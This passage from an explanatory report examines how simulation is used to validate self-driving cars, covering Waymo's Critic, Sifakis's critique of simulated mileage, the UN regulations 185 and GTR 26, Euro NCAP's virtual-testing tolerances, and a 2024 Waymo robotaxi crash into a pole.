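An automated "Critic" then checks both the simulated and the road miles for safety problems, traffic violations and uncomfortable braking. Engineers concentrate on the most complex cases.

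Using the Critic to judge both kinds of driving avoids the problem in the BERT 2 robot study, where people and an automatic checker applied the same requirement differently. But if the Critic misses a type of dangerous behaviour in one setting, it will probably miss it in the other, and the verdicts will agree. Waymo presents the Critic as a way to stop the driving software from "grading its own homework", though the company built both. Regular checks by people who have not seen the Critic's verdict would show how often it is wrong.

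Waymo puts its simulated distance at "tens of billions" of miles but does not make clear whether this is a weekly figure or a total. If it is a total of 20 billion, Waymo has simulated about 100 miles for every mile driven on the road. Its accounts of closed-loop simulation and the Critic do not give a coverage percentage or a rate of agreement with physical tests.

### Sifakis's objection to simulated mileage

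Some American companies have claimed 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident. Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who shared the 2007 Turing Award, called this meaningless as a technical argument. 肖 (2026) reported his views in October for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, in *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* ("A conversation with Turing Award winner Sifakis").

A company that reports simulated miles should state the weather, road conditions and vehicle configuration behind the figure, and show how those miles relate to physical ones. Otherwise a billion simulated miles on an empty, dry motorway would count as much as a billion in city traffic.

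Sifakis's more basic objection is that nobody has a theory of coverage for self-driving vehicles. Engineers need a criterion that shows their tests have covered every kind of dangerous situation. He says such criteria are mature for conventional software but do not exist for automated vehicles, so there is no scientific basis for declaring a robotaxi safe.

He estimates that a car performs about 15 types of manoeuvre. Testers can verify each one separately, but they must also verify the combinations, which is harder. Even two different manoeuvres in a row give 15 × 14 = 210 ordered pairs. Testing every pair in every cell of the 360-cell grid would take 75,600 tests, without varying speed or distance.

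The objection is strong against mileage totals but sets too high a standard for coverage. Even in conventional software, full coverage does not prove that a program is correct. A test that runs the line "divide a by b" with b = 2 covers that line, but the program will still fail when b is 0. Coverage does show engineers which code they have not tested, and situation coverage can show them which situations they have not tested a car in, if the limits of the measure are clear.

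The best reply from company practice is that simulation does not have to prove safety by itself. Waymo uses simulation to find and fix faults before they appear on the road. It bases its claim that the car makes streets safer on its road record, which includes hazards that nobody thought to list. NVIDIA's Sim2Val comes closer to the link that Sifakis wants, because it uses paired tests to calculate how much the simulations add to the physical evidence.

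This answers part of the objection, but a road record becomes convincing only after the public has shared the road with the car, and it applies to the cities and software versions in which the company collected it. Sim2Val also supports Sifakis's point about large totals, because extra simulated miles add almost nothing when simulated and physical results are only weakly correlated. Neither method shows that the tests included every important danger.

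Sifakis has a professional interest in the debate. Since June he has been chief scientific adviser to the AI centre of Caocao, a Chinese ride-hailing company that plans to have 100,000 robotaxis by 2030. He praised China for writing rules and testing compliance, and contrasted this with the United States, which relies on figures that companies choose to publish. His argument about coverage doesn't depend on that comparison, and the new UN rules address some of his concerns about coverage.

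### What the UN rules require of a simulator

The United Nations combines audits, tests and in-service monitoring in its New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving (NATM), guidance that Siemens dates to February 2021.

Under NATM, a simulation counts as evidence only if the manufacturer can show that it is credible. The guidance asks about five properties:

- **Capability:** what the simulation can model, and the risks of relying on it.
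- **Accuracy:** how closely it reproduces measured data.
- **Correctness:** whether its data and algorithms are sound.
- **Usability:** what training and experience its users need.
- **Fitness for purpose:** whether it suits the ADS and the conditions under assessment.

A very accurate tyre model could therefore fail the last test if the manufacturer used it to support a claim about cameras in fog.

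In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum turned this approach into two closely related sets of rules. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognize each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also serves countries with other systems, such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

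The rules are stricter about documentation than about accuracy. London, in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, an article for the simulator company rFpro, summarizes what the draft global regulation asked manufacturers to provide:

- a description of each simulation toolchain, with its scope, limitations and assumptions;
- the sources of uncertainty, with numerical estimates of error;
- the results of validation tests, with an explanation of any discrepancy between simulation and reality.

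The draft required quality in proportion to the risk but set no minimum fidelity. A late amendment, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), added a separate paragraph on documenting each toolchain's scope and limitations. Under this rule, a team using CARLA's standard weather settings would presumably have to disclose that those settings do not model spray. The team might still be able to count its rain tests, but an assessor could ask what other evidence it had.

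### Coverage as a legal requirement

Regulation 185 also makes coverage part of the approval process. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the relevant paragraphs. A manufacturer must explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage", where ODD is the operational design domain. The scenarios must include normal driving, critical situations, system failures and conditions at the edge of the domain. Assessors can reject a safety case (the manufacturer's documented argument that the car is safe enough) if the tests do not provide reasonable coverage.

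The regulation measures coverage both by the scenarios tested and by the driving abilities the car demonstrated in them. The second measure addresses a weakness of simple counts, in which a pedestrian on a distant pavement can count as coverage of pedestrians.

Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has a commercial reason to emphasize these paragraphs. It also writes that miles driven are "not evidence" under the regulation, which is hard to reconcile with the regulation's use of real-world tests. The quoted text supports the narrower conclusion that a mileage total can't replace a coverage argument.

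Manufacturers still choose the coverage metric and the target. In the 360-cell grid, one company could require a test in every cell while another requires only that every pair of conditions be tested, and both could report 100% coverage. The assessor has to decide whether each choice is reasonable, and two assessors might disagree.

The regulation also calls for an assessment of whether the combined coverage of virtual, track and road tests is sufficient. A team that simulates every cell and repeats twelve of them on a track has a combined coverage of 100%, even though most cells were tested only in simulation.

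The co-chair of the drafting group said that both texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. The track-test provisions apply when an assessor conducts or requires a confirmatory track test, so there is no universal number of physical tests. A European Commission proposal from April, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, explains that assessors may run confirmatory tests virtually if the toolchain is suitable.

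That flexibility is reasonable because the technology changes quickly and manufacturers would soon prepare for a fixed list of track tests. But if an assessor confirms a simulated result with the manufacturer's own simulator, both results can contain the same error. A physical test or a simulator from another source would be a better check.

### Which rules are in force

Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. In its notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object, after which the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of the parties disagree. A UN official told the news agency AFP that it was expected to take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*.

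The global technical regulation does not directly bind manufacturers. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each country is expected to start its own process for incorporating the text and may decide it can't.

| Rule | Applies to | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | approval of ADSs | objection period runs to late January 2027 |
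| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | ADSs | adopted, but binding only through national law |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | fully automated vehicles in the EU | in force, amended in March 2026 |
| UN Regulation No. 171 | driver assistance | in force since September 2024 |
| China's GB 44721—2026 | automated driving | published in August, applies from 1 July 2027 |

Manufacturers seeking EU approval already face rules on simulation. The EU regulation, published on EUR-Lex, includes criteria for judging virtual test results. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended it in March 2026. The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) provides technical guidance on assessing the credibility of a simulation toolchain. UN Regulation No. 171, also on EUR-Lex, contains a similar annex for systems in which the driver remains responsible.

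According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told the UN working group that the country was basing its national rule on the draft global regulation, with more detailed provisions. In the United States, NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance. It has proposed a chapter on validation and is accepting comments until July 2027.

Work on the UN rules continues. In October, GlobalAutoRegs (2026) listed a British paper that found some requirements in Regulation 185 with no matching instructions for assessors, and some instructions with no matching requirement. The next phase will also cover credibility and testing. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing*, a separate group wants to extend virtual testing to other vehicle rules but still has to agree on uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility. Those terms would determine how much a simulator may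 differ from a physical test.

### Euro NCAP's numerical tolerances

Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings but cannot approve or ban them, has already proposed numbers for this. Its *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025), which applied from January 2026, lets manufacturers use simulation to predict how functions such as automatic emergency braking will perform.

The check works as follows:

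1. The manufacturer compares its simulation with its own physical tests and submits the results.
2. It uses the simulation to predict the car's performance across a grid of test conditions.
3. Euro NCAP picks cells at random, and the manufacturer supplies the simulated data for them.
4. Euro NCAP tests those cells physically and compares the results.
5. If the results do not match well enough, the manufacturer may be able to simulate again.

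This order is a major strength because the manufacturer must commit to its predictions before it sees Euro NCAP's physical test results. Random selection also prevents the manufacturer from confining the checks to cells where its model works well. The manufacturer must use the same vehicle and environment models throughout, where applicable. Euro NCAP also rejects physically impossible data, which should exclude results like the tyre forces in the J-turn simulations.

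The table gives the largest accepted differences between simulation and physical test. All of them were provisional in the first version of the protocol.

| Type of test | Time to collision when braking starts | Time to collision when the warning starts | Impact speed | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching a road user in the same lane | 0.2 s | 0.2 s | 1.0 m/s | remaining distance: 1.0 m |
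| Turning across traffic | 0.2 s | 0.2 s | 1.0 m/s | – |
| Road user crossing ahead | 0.25 s | 0.5 s | 1.0 m/s | – |
| Leaving the lane | – | – | – | distance to lane edge: 0.2 m |

A simulation and a physical test can disagree about whether the car collides and still fall within these limits. For example, if the simulated car stops 0.8 metres short of a stationary vehicle and the physical car hits it at 0.9 metres per second (about 3 km/h), the remaining distances differ by 0.8 metres and the impact speeds by 0.9 metres per second, both within the limits. These tolerances are reasonable for predicting a graded safety rating, where a very gentle impact differs little from a stop, but they would be too loose for a test that the car fails on any contact.

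Euro NCAP also compares the shapes of the simulated and physical acceleration curves and requires a similarity score of at least 0.5. It first shifts the simulated curve so that braking starts at the same moment in both. The shift allows a fair comparison of how hard the cars brake, but it removes any difference in when they start braking. The limits in the table account for that difference only in the standard range of conditions. In the extended range, the protocol uses only the similarity score. A simulated car that brakes 0.3 seconds too early at 50 km/h has an extra 4.2 metres in which to stop, and could still score well.

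### How many physical tests Euro NCAP uses

For its own comparison, a manufacturer must physically test the corner cases at the extremes of the grid and usually three to five others. The test with a stationary car ahead has a grid of five speeds and seven positions, or 35 cells. With one test per corner, the manufacturer would run seven to nine physical tests, about a quarter of the grid. The same rule applies to the test of leaving the road, which has 36 cells.

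In each group of scenarios, at least 75% of Euro NCAP's own checks must then meet the criteria. The reliability of this rule depends on the number of checks. The table shows the chance that a simulation would be accepted if it met the criteria in 60% or 90% of all cells.

| Random checks | Matches needed | Accurate in 60% of cells | Accurate in 90% of cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 48% | 95% |
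| 8 | 6 | 32% | 96% |

A poor simulation has almost an even chance of acceptance with four checks. Using eight reduces that risk without making it harder for a good simulation to pass. A result of 75% also does not identify which cells failed. The rule treats a simulator whose errors fall on both sides of the physical result the same as one that is always too optimistic, which is more worrying.

Manufacturers are allowed to assume perfect perception in these simulations. The virtual sensors must have the same position, range and field of view as the real ones, but they detect every object in view. A simulated car can therefore miss a child behind a parked van but not a cyclist in plain sight. In the experiments with the small robot car and with simulated street scenes, simulation differed most from reality in perception. Euro NCAP's physical checks include real perception, so they may reveal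 a large difference, but only in the cells Euro NCAP selects.

The protocol is therefore better suited to checking braking and vehicle motion than to validating a complete ADS. Its sequence of prediction, random selection and physical testing would also work for an ADS if the tolerances covered cases where the simulated and physical tests give different verdicts, and if the simulation included the sensors.

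### A robotaxi that hit a pole

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car in Phoenix struck a wooden utility pole at about 8 miles per hour while pulling over in an alley. In June, Waymo recalled 672 vehicles. Its defect report to NHTSA described a fault that required three conditions:

- the pole stood within the road, and the car's map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface;
- the perception software gave the pole a low "damage score", a rating of how harmful a collision with it would be;
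- the pole was in the car's intended path.

Waymo corrected both the software and the map.

It is tempting to conclude that simulation missed the fault, but the description of the defect doesn't establish this. US rules require a company to report the defect, the vehicles affected, the events that led to the recall and the remedy. They do not require a list of the tests that the software passed before its release. Several explanations are compatible with the crash:

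- **A gap in coverage.** No test included a pole inside the edge of the road. The 360-cell grid would have had this gap, because it lists moving road users but no fixed objects.
- **A gap between simulation and reality.** A test included such a pole, but the software gave the simulated version a higher damage score than the real one.
- **A missing component.** The simulator gave the planner a correct list of obstacles, so the test never used the software that calculated the score.
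- **A misjudged result.** The simulated car touched the pole, but the pass criterion ignored the contact or the team considered it unimportant.

Only the second explanation is a clear case of false confidence caused by an inaccurate simulator. The first would require more scenarios, the third a different test setup, and the fourth a better criterion.

An investigator could distinguish between these explanations using the test records and the pre-recall software. Running that software in a simulated copy of the alley would show whether the simulator could reproduce the crash. If it could, the fault probably lay in the choice of tests or the judgement of their results. The investigator would have to use the simulator as it was before the crash, because engineers who know about the pole may improve the part that had been wrong.

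London expects the UN's documentation rules to help with such investigations, because an authority could review the development process after an incident. For the Phoenix crash, the records would need to show whether any test had included a pole in the road, which parts of the ADS ran in that test, and what counted as a pass.
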